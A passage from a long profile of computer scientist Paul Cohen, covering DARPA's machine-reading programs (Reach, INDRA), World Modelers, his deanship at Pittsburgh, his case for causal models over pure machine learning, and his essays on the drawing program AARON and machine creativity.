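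In the next test, programs had to extract the main findings of ten papers. They found between 55% and 76% of the simple ones, mostly cases where one protein binds to or phosphorylates another. But of the 21 indirect and compound findings, such as that one protein phosphorylates another only when it is bound to a third, one program found four and the other three found none. This is a serious weakness for building causal models, because many steps in a cell depend on such conditions.

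Reach was the program that extracted the most correct interactions per day in MITRE's first test, according to its developers' analysis. A team at the University of Arizona built it with a $3.6 million DARPA grant. According to the university, one of the leaders was Clayton Morrison, Cohen's former colleague at USC. Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues explain in *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms* (2018) that Reach relies mainly on 154 rule templates that specialists can read and change. It first finds the names of proteins and other molecules, then the reactions they take part in, and finally whatever promotes or blocks those reactions. It also has to keep track of reversals. For instance, if a decrease in one protein increases a reaction, the protein itself holds the reaction back.

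Reach takes about 4.5 seconds per paper, and the team ran it on more than a million papers. They used the results to look for mutations that drive cancer. If two genes are each mutated in 20% of patients and the mutations are independent, about 4% of patients should have both. If far fewer do, the two mutations may affect the same chain of proteins, so a tumour gains little from having both.

But there are so many possible groups of genes that some will show this pattern by chance. This is the multiple comparisons problem, which Cohen had studied at Amherst. An existing method, Mutex, reduces this problem by testing only groups of genes connected by known interactions. The databases it used covered an estimated 1–3% of the literature, so the team added the interactions that Reach had found. With the larger network, Mutex found new candidates in seven of 16 cancer types, including seven genes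 in breast cancer that it had not found with the databases alone or without any network.

The larger network didn't always help. In sarcoma, for example, Mutex found 22 candidates with the databases alone and 15 after the team added Reach's interactions. An outside cancer researcher checked 51 of the new hypotheses against the literature and judged 65% correct. The share was 80% among the 21 based on interactions that Reach had found at least twice. These percentages measure how often the literature supported Reach's interactions. Showing that the genes drive cancer would take laboratory work.

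Many of Reach's mistakes were basic. It identified the chemical BPA as a protein of the same name, and it treated a sentence about investigating *whether* one protein promotes another as a claim that it does. It sometimes reversed cause and effect in complicated sentences.

One way to reduce such errors is to compare several readers. In *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining and curated databases*, Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023) ran six readers, including Reach, on 567,507 articles, about two-thirds of which were only abstracts. INDRA combined the output with existing databases, removed duplicates and corrected names, which left about 900,000 distinct statements. Surprisingly, about 81% of the statements that came from reading were each found by only one reader.

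Repetition helps only up to a point, because a program can make the same mistake many times. One reader found ten papers in which the proteins MAOA and MAOB supposedly bind to each other, but all ten were about a statistical association. Bachman and colleagues therefore separate random errors from systematic ones:

Pr(statement is wrong) = s + (1 − s)rᵏ

Here k is the number of times the reader found the statement, r is the reader's rate of random error, and s is its rate of systematic error. If r is 0.3 and s is 0.05, a statement found once has about a 34% chance of being wrong. Finding it twice lowers the chance to about 14%, but repetition can't lower it below 5%. INDRA stores this probability along with the sentences behind each statement. In 1985, Cheeseman recommended much the same combination when he argued against Cohen's endorsements.

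### Explaining what drugs do

In the last stage of Big Mechanism, MITRE gave the teams 20 results from a published experiment, each showing that a drug had changed the amount of some protein in melanoma cells. The programs had to explain each result with a chain of interactions leading from the drug to the protein. Every link needed a source, and a team had to use the same model for all 20 results. The two best systems gave plausible explanations for 19 and 17 of them.

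This was the program's most impressive result, but the teams knew the outcomes in advance. Finding a plausible path to a known result is easier than predicting a new one, especially in a large network. MITRE deliberately tested explanation rather than prediction and recommended that laboratories test the systems' hypotheses.

Cohen described the program in *Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Science*, published by Defense Media Network in 2018. He gave the example of a 2016 experiment that started from a published model of 336 genes. The software found and read 95,000 papers, extracted nearly a million causal claims, and filtered and assembled them into a model that explained 25 known effects of drugs. This took less than a day. Cohen wrote that the "machines worked alone" and that no human could have done the same.

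Cohen was right about the scale, but people had supplied the initial model, and every team in the formal evaluation relied on human expertise somewhere. Some specialists removed misread interactions by hand, and others wrote rules to filter out biologically impossible ones. Machine reading supplied 40% and 62% of the links in the explanations from the best two systems. These results are better evidence for a partnership between people and machines than for machines working alone.

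Cohen also wanted a partnership between people and machines. In his article, he criticised the "heroic" view of science, in which a lone genius makes the discovery, and AI projects that try to build such a genius. He argued that early discovery programs concentrated on the moment of insight but did none of the daily work, such as reading papers, running experiments and cleaning up data. He thought it more productive to ask how machines could help people make discoveries. For example, a program might compare millions of papers and pick out odd results that could be errors, fraud or something new.

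### Communicating with Computers

In Communicating with Computers, another of his DARPA programs, Cohen returned to the questions behind Robot Baby and Wubble World. He explains the program using the example of a three-year-old who has just put one wooden block on top of another. If you say "Add another one", she puts a third block on top. The instruction doesn't specify what to add or where, but she understands from what she has just done. Computers generally had too little sense of context to do this, and Cohen points out that nearly all language depends on context.

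Some of the research that followed stayed close to his example. A team at the University of Illinois collected 509 typed conversations in which one person told another how to build block structures in the video game Minecraft. Researchers could use the conversations to train programs to give or follow such instructions.

### World Modelers

Cohen designed and Elliott managed World Modelers, the successor to Big Mechanism. Big Mechanism had built models out of fragments of text, but for many problems scientists already have good models of the parts. A food shortage, for instance, may depend on rainfall, soil, prices, migration and war. Specialists have modelled these factors separately for decades, but joining the models is slow. Cohen cites an Australian study of land use that combined nine models and took roughly 100 person-years of work.

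The program was meant to make this much faster. DARPA's *World Modelers* says that the program's questions would typically concern regions within a country and look one to five years ahead, with food insecurity as the first case. A joined model might trace the effects of a drought from rivers to harvests to food prices, and show how an intervention would change the outcome. The American Institutes for Research's *DARPA World Modelers* describes the aim as helping policymakers prevent humanitarian disasters in East Africa or respond to them quickly.

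The funded teams worked on different parts of the problem. At USC's Information Sciences Institute, Yolanda Gil led MINT, a four-year, $13 million project to combine models of water, farming, economics and society, as Dawson (2018) reports. A Columbia University team worked from 2018 to 2022 on models of how food is produced, moved, stored and eaten, according to Columbia Climate School's *A Symbiotic Agent-Based Network Platform Linking Expert Knowledge and Machine Learning*. The team wanted analysts to be able to see how an intervention would affect households as well as whole countries.

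In an article for Defense Media Network, Cohen explains why joining models is hard. A program has to determine whether one model's output means the same thing as another's input, but most fields lack the standard vocabularies that biology has. If the models affect each other, they should run together, even though one may represent time in days and another in years. Data may also be missing. A good research assistant who needs the average income of a neighbourhood might estimate it from house prices, tax records and the number of cars in driveways, but a program can't come up with that estimate without knowledge of what income is. In 2018 Cohen wrote that machines could not yet build complicated combinations of models without people.

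## Dean at Pittsburgh and later work, 2017 to 2026

Cohen left DARPA in 2017 to become the first dean of the University of Pittsburgh's School of Computing and Information. The university formed the school by merging its School of Information Sciences with its computer science department. Patricia Beeson, the provost, felt that Pitt's work in computing was "too diffuse", according to the University Times' *School proposal goes to trustees*. The trustees approved the new school in October 2016, with $30 million over five years for faculty, degree programs and research, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *New School of Computing and Information Will Address Emerging Trends* (2016). The school, Pitt's first new school or college since 1995, opened on July 1, 2017, and Cohen took over on August 1.

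Cohen already had a plan for what such a school should teach. In *A Return to Polymathy*, Cohen (2015) argued that universities should train polymaths, by which he meant people who understand what different fields have in common. One of his examples is regulation, in which a system senses its state, compares it with the state it should be in, and responds. He thought tumours, sudden market crashes and melting ice caps might look much alike to someone who saw each as a failure of regulation. In Pitt Magazine's *Model School* (2018), he said he wanted students who could walk into "any lab, dance studio, factory floor, or hospital" and understand in computational terms what was going on.

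He knew this was hard to teach. At Arizona he had designed an introductory course called Great Ideas of the Information Age. Five professors taught it with varying success, and he came to think it was too abstract for beginners.

The changes at Pitt were more conventional. The University of Pittsburgh's *SCI Celebrates Three Years of Accomplishments* reports that the school gained approval in fall 2018 to admit freshmen directly. The school also developed joint majors with other parts of the university, including one in computational biology, and its faculty redesigned the master's degree in library and information science. In *Paul Cohen Transition*, the letter announcing Cohen's departure as dean, Beeson's successor Cudd (2020) adds that the incoming class had more women and students from underrepresented minorities. Both sources are the university's own lists of achievements and don't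 show whether the students became polymaths.

Cohen centered his research plans on the Modeling and Managing Complicated Systems Institute, or momacs, which he announced in May 2018. Like DARPA's World Modelers program, it was meant to help people build models of large problems and use them to test interventions. Early topics included the opioid epidemic and food insecurity. In Pittwire's *New Institute Aims for Global Leadership in Computer Modeling and Simulation*, Cohen predicted that presidents and company executives would one day ask their advisers for models instead of gut feelings. He stepped down as dean on July 1, 2020, to return to the faculty and direct the institute.

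### "If humans cannot, then machines must"

Cohen (2020) explains the thinking behind this work in *Modeling and Managing Complicated Systems*, a three-page document dated March 5. He starts from the premise that the world consists of connected systems that work at very different scales of space and time. Researchers specialise, the literature is too big to read, the data have gaps and the models don't fit together. People read slowly and can hold only a few things in mind, so he suspects that they cannot understand such systems without help.

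His other premise is that people depend on these systems for survival and can wreck them. He illustrates it with the 1961 Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending out signals that others could detect. The equation's last term is how long such a civilisation keeps sending signals, which Cohen treats as the lifespan of an intelligent species. He argues that a species that can "mess up" the systems it depends on, but has no models of them, survives only through resilience and luck. He writes that he is "terrified that we don't know how to act" and concludes, "If humans cannot, then machines must."

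That "must" expresses a need, so the argument gives a reason to try but doesn't show that machines will succeed. Cohen also weakens his first premise by adding that people can build models of interacting systems, but that it is "hugely expensive". He seems to mean that people can't build enough of them quickly enough. This claim is easier to defend, since he could point to the land-use study that took about 100 person-years.

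Even a good model doesn't guarantee good decisions. Governments have had climate models for decades, and global emissions rose for most of that time. Checking the machines' work would also be hard, because people who can't understand a system unaided will struggle to tell whether a machine's model of it is right. Cohen expects scholars to explore the models and test ideas on them, which would expose some errors, but he doesn't discuss what happens when people rely on a model that is wrong.

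In 2012 he had called the risk of human extinction from AI "near zero" and said the danger came mostly from people. The 2020 paper has the same outlook, with human ignorance as the threat and machines as part of the remedy.

Cohen calls the remedy push science. Machines would assemble published results into causal models, keep the models up to date and deliver them to researchers, who would read individual papers only when they needed to. In what he calls pull science, researchers sit in "monastic chambers" and read one paper at a time, as if each were a piece of a jigsaw puzzle. Hardly anyone reads most papers, so many publicly funded results are lost.

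The model would then replace the paper as the basic unit of scholarship. A review article can describe how a group of proteins interact, but a computer model would also let a cancer researcher simulate blocking one protein, see the predicted effect on the others, and then decide whether the experiment is worth doing.

### Machine learning and the question "why?"

Cohen didn't think machine learning would build these models, though he expected some of his audience to think it would. He argued that, with few exceptions, machine learning finds patterns and associations but not the causes or mechanisms behind them, and that it mostly solves classification and prediction problems. So it generally can't answer the question "why?"

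The difference between an association and a cause matters most when someone wants to intervene. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. But 33 of the 100 patients who take it die, compared with 18 of the 100 who don't, because most of those who take it are severely ill.

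If the hospital's records show only who took the drug and who died, a program trained on them will learn that taking the drug goes with a higher risk of death. That is a correct prediction, but it is useless for deciding whether to prescribe the drug:

Pr(death | the patient took the drug) = 33%

Pr(death | doctors give everyone the drug) = 22.5%

Pr(death | doctors give no one the drug) = 30%

To work out the last two figures, the program would need to be given data on how ill the patients were, along with the fact that this influenced who got the drug.

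Cohen's solution was to have machines get causes and mechanisms from scientific papers and existing models, where people had already written them down. He wrote that machine learning had contributed "almost nothing" to his DARPA programs, which he had designed to push AI researchers beyond correlation. But the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt School of Computing and Information Announces Modeling and Managing Complicated Systems*, which publicized his institute, says that members would use machine learning to analyse "massive data sets" and build simulations from the results.

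Two months after Cohen's paper, OpenAI published its work on GPT-3, a language model that could write fluently on many subjects. Language models are a product of machine learning and learn associations, but they learn them from text, which is full of explanations. A model that has learned from medical papers can explain why a drug that helps people seems to kill them, because doctors and statisticians have often written about this problem. Cohen had treated machine learning and reading the literature as alternatives, but language models combine them. By 2026 researchers "routinely used" them to search, summarise and synthesise the literature, according to *Writing science that humans and machines can read* (Parkinson, 2026).

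How well programs extract causes from papers depends on how clearly the papers state them. *PubMedCausal* (2026) presents a collection of biomedical text with the causal claims marked, and gives results for a baseline model, a starting point for others to improve on. The score is F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's answers that are right, and R is the share of the marked claims that the model finds. The baseline scored 88% when the text stated the cause explicitly and 39% when the reader had to infer it, as in "she stopped taking the drug and the fever came back". It scored only 5% when cause and effect were in different sentences, but that figure is unreliable because it rests on five matched pairs.

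The gap between 88% and 39% gives Cohen some support, because spotting a stated cause takes less understanding than working out an unstated one. MITRE found something similar in Big Mechanism, where the reading programs did well on simple findings and badly on compound ones. But this is one baseline's result, and stronger models may do better. The test also measures whether a program finds the causes a text describes, not whether the text is right. Cohen's own programs had the same limit, since they took their causes from papers and their results depended on scientists having done the experiments properly.

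Other researchers have gone beyond extraction and used language models to propose mechanisms. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) start with a cause and an effect described in a text and use language models to fill in the events between them. If the text says that a drought led to a famine, a model might add failed harvests and then rising food prices. Allein and Moens check the proposed links against 1,560 causal pairs that scientists have validated. This work comes close to the task that Cohen said machine learning generally couldn't do. The check has a weakness, because a link can be valid in general without having played any part in the case at hand; a famine may follow a drought mainly because a war closed the roads.

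*From Papers to Mechanisms* (2026) describes a system designed to avoid such guesses. It accepts evidence only if the wording matches a passage in the original paper, and it records the passage's source and role, such as reporting an experiment. If the papers don't supply a step in a mechanism, the system leaves a gap instead of letting the language model fill it from memory. Cohen's 1983 endorsements had a similar purpose, since they kept the reasons for a conclusion attached to it.

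Tools from Big Mechanism are also still in use. *Reconstructing Biological Pathways by Applying Selective Incremental Learning* (2025), a study of small language models, used one of them, INDRA, to assemble a reference set of 517 known regulatory relationships among 399 proteins.

Cohen's distinction between association and cause still holds, and a program that predicts well from hospital records may give bad advice about treatment. He was also right to look to the literature for causes. But he expected too little from machine learning, which now does much of the reading he wanted machines to do.

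Push science has only partly come about. People now publicly discuss whether something might replace the scientific paper, for instance in *The next unit of science* (Requarth, 2026). But a scientist who asks a language model to summarise 500 papers is still pulling information, and gets more text in answer to one person's question. Cohen wanted shared models that anyone could run and that would reach researchers without their having to ask.

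### Present work

Cohen kept working on machine reading after he stepped down as dean. In his 2021 talk *Knowing the World, Neglected Literature and the Foresight of James Allen*, he discussed the many neglected documents that each contain little information but together fill in details of how the world works. People don't have the patience to read thousands of minor results. Machines can read them, but Cohen asked how deeply a program has to understand them for the effort to be worthwhile.

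He is now a professor of computer science at Pittsburgh and chief executive of Causerie.AI, a company that "extracts knowledge from text at scale", according to his biography in Right Click Save, an online magazine about digital art.

A web and news search that did not cover Cohen's academic papers found no statement by him since 2022 about language models or the risks of AI. His closest comments on current AI are in three essays that Right Click Save commissioned for a 2026 series. The essays are about the language of digital art and about AARON, a drawing program that his father, the painter Harold Cohen, began in the early 1970s and developed for more than four decades.

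### How AARON drew a line

One essay explains how AARON drew lines that looked hand-drawn. In 2023 Harold Cohen's studio manager found an early version of the method on a faded printout in a notebook. Paul Cohen worked out what the code did and rewrote it in Python.

The program builds a line from short segments, each of which strays from the direct route to the target by a random angle within a certain range. Without correction, the line would usually overshoot the target and spiral around it, so after each segment the program measures how far it still has to go and how sharply it has to turn. It can leave a large error uncorrected when the target is far away, but when the target is close it narrows the range of angles so that the next segment points more directly at it.

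People's hands wobble, and they correct the wobble as they draw. Harold Cohen thought viewers see these corrections as signs of intention. A computer can draw a perfectly straight line, so he had to add random errors for the program to correct to make its lines look deliberate.

At exhibitions in 1977, visitors first assumed that an artist had made the drawings in advance and fed them to the machine. When they learned otherwise, they talked about the machine as if it were a person with a sense of humour. Harold Cohen wrote that he knew of nothing in the program to account for the personality they saw in it.

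### The constructive stance

People readily see a personality in a drawing machine, which raises the question of how an artist should describe one. In *The Trouble with Terminology*, Cohen (2026) examines words such as "creativity", "collaboration" and "boldness". He thinks nobody knows what these words mean, though everyone assumes they do. The words can also suggest things the speaker doesn't intend. If an artist says that a program collaborates, people may infer that it shares the artist's goals and wants to help.

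The philosopher Daniel Dennett had offered one way to handle such language, which he called the intentional stance. People who take this stance explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program, for instance, may do well to assume that it wants to win. Dennett claimed only that this description is useful, not that the system really has desires.

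Cohen finds this too permissive for art, because anyone can say a program's boldness shows in its drawings without explaining what that means. His alternative, the constructive stance, requires the artist to define the word by what the program observably does. A bold program might be one that makes broad strokes in bright colours across the canvas. The artist may then say the program really generates boldness, though Cohen doesn't claim this is the same as human boldness. He leaves aside whether machines have mental states, a debate he says "grows more complicated by the day".

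He expects such definitions to improve as people write more programs. Another artist might produce boldness in a different way, and eventually someone would work out what the programs have in common. He says the same happened to the word "learning". AI researchers built hundreds of learning programs, noticed that the programs shared problems such as overfitting, and developed mathematics that distinguished different kinds of learning.

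Cohen and Dennett disagree less than they seem to, because their stances have different purposes. Dennett wanted to predict systems too complicated to explain in any other way, while Cohen wants artists to explain programs they wrote themselves. Cohen's rule also allows a mistake much like one he criticised in his 1991 survey. Other researchers had defined a behaviour only by the program that produced it, and an artist could likewise define boldness as whatever a particular program does. Comparison with other programs may eventually correct a poor definition, but until then the constructive stance ensures only that readers know what the artist means.

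### Can a program be creative?

The essay on creativity applies this rule to AARON. The program could produce original drawings endlessly, but they all strongly resembled one another. The program had to change before it could make a new kind of drawing, and until then Harold Cohen had always made the changes.

Around 2010 he considered whether AARON could learn to improve itself, and saw several obstacles. He didn't know how to describe a picture to the program in a way that matched what he saw in it. When a drawing failed, it was hard to tell which of the program's many decisions had caused the failure. There was also no objective measure of success in art.

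Cohen thinks machine learning has since made progress on the first two. Deep learning finds useful features in pictures without anyone defining them, and reinforcement learning can identify which decisions led to a good result. He writes that with enough data and computing power, art programs can probably "learn to do better".

Following his father, Harold Cohen, he doesn't think this would make them creative. Harold held that a creative program must be able to change its own standards for what is worth making, as well as its code. A program that learns to produce pictures people like has become better at meeting a standard that people set. Paul Cohen writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has built a program that is creative in his father's sense, because people still guide art programs by programming them, prompting them or voting on the results. But he "wouldn't bet against" someone building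 one.

The test is hard to apply. If someone asked a language model to criticise its own pictures, write new standards and work to those, it would in a sense have changed its criteria. Cohen could reply that a person started the process and that the model's taste came from its training. But human artists also learn their taste from teachers and other people's art. Harold Cohen seems to have seen this difficulty, since he asked whether "enough" of the chain of criteria could ever be inside a program. Neither he nor his son says how much is enough. Under the constructive stance, they would need to describe what a program must do to show that it had changed its own criteria.
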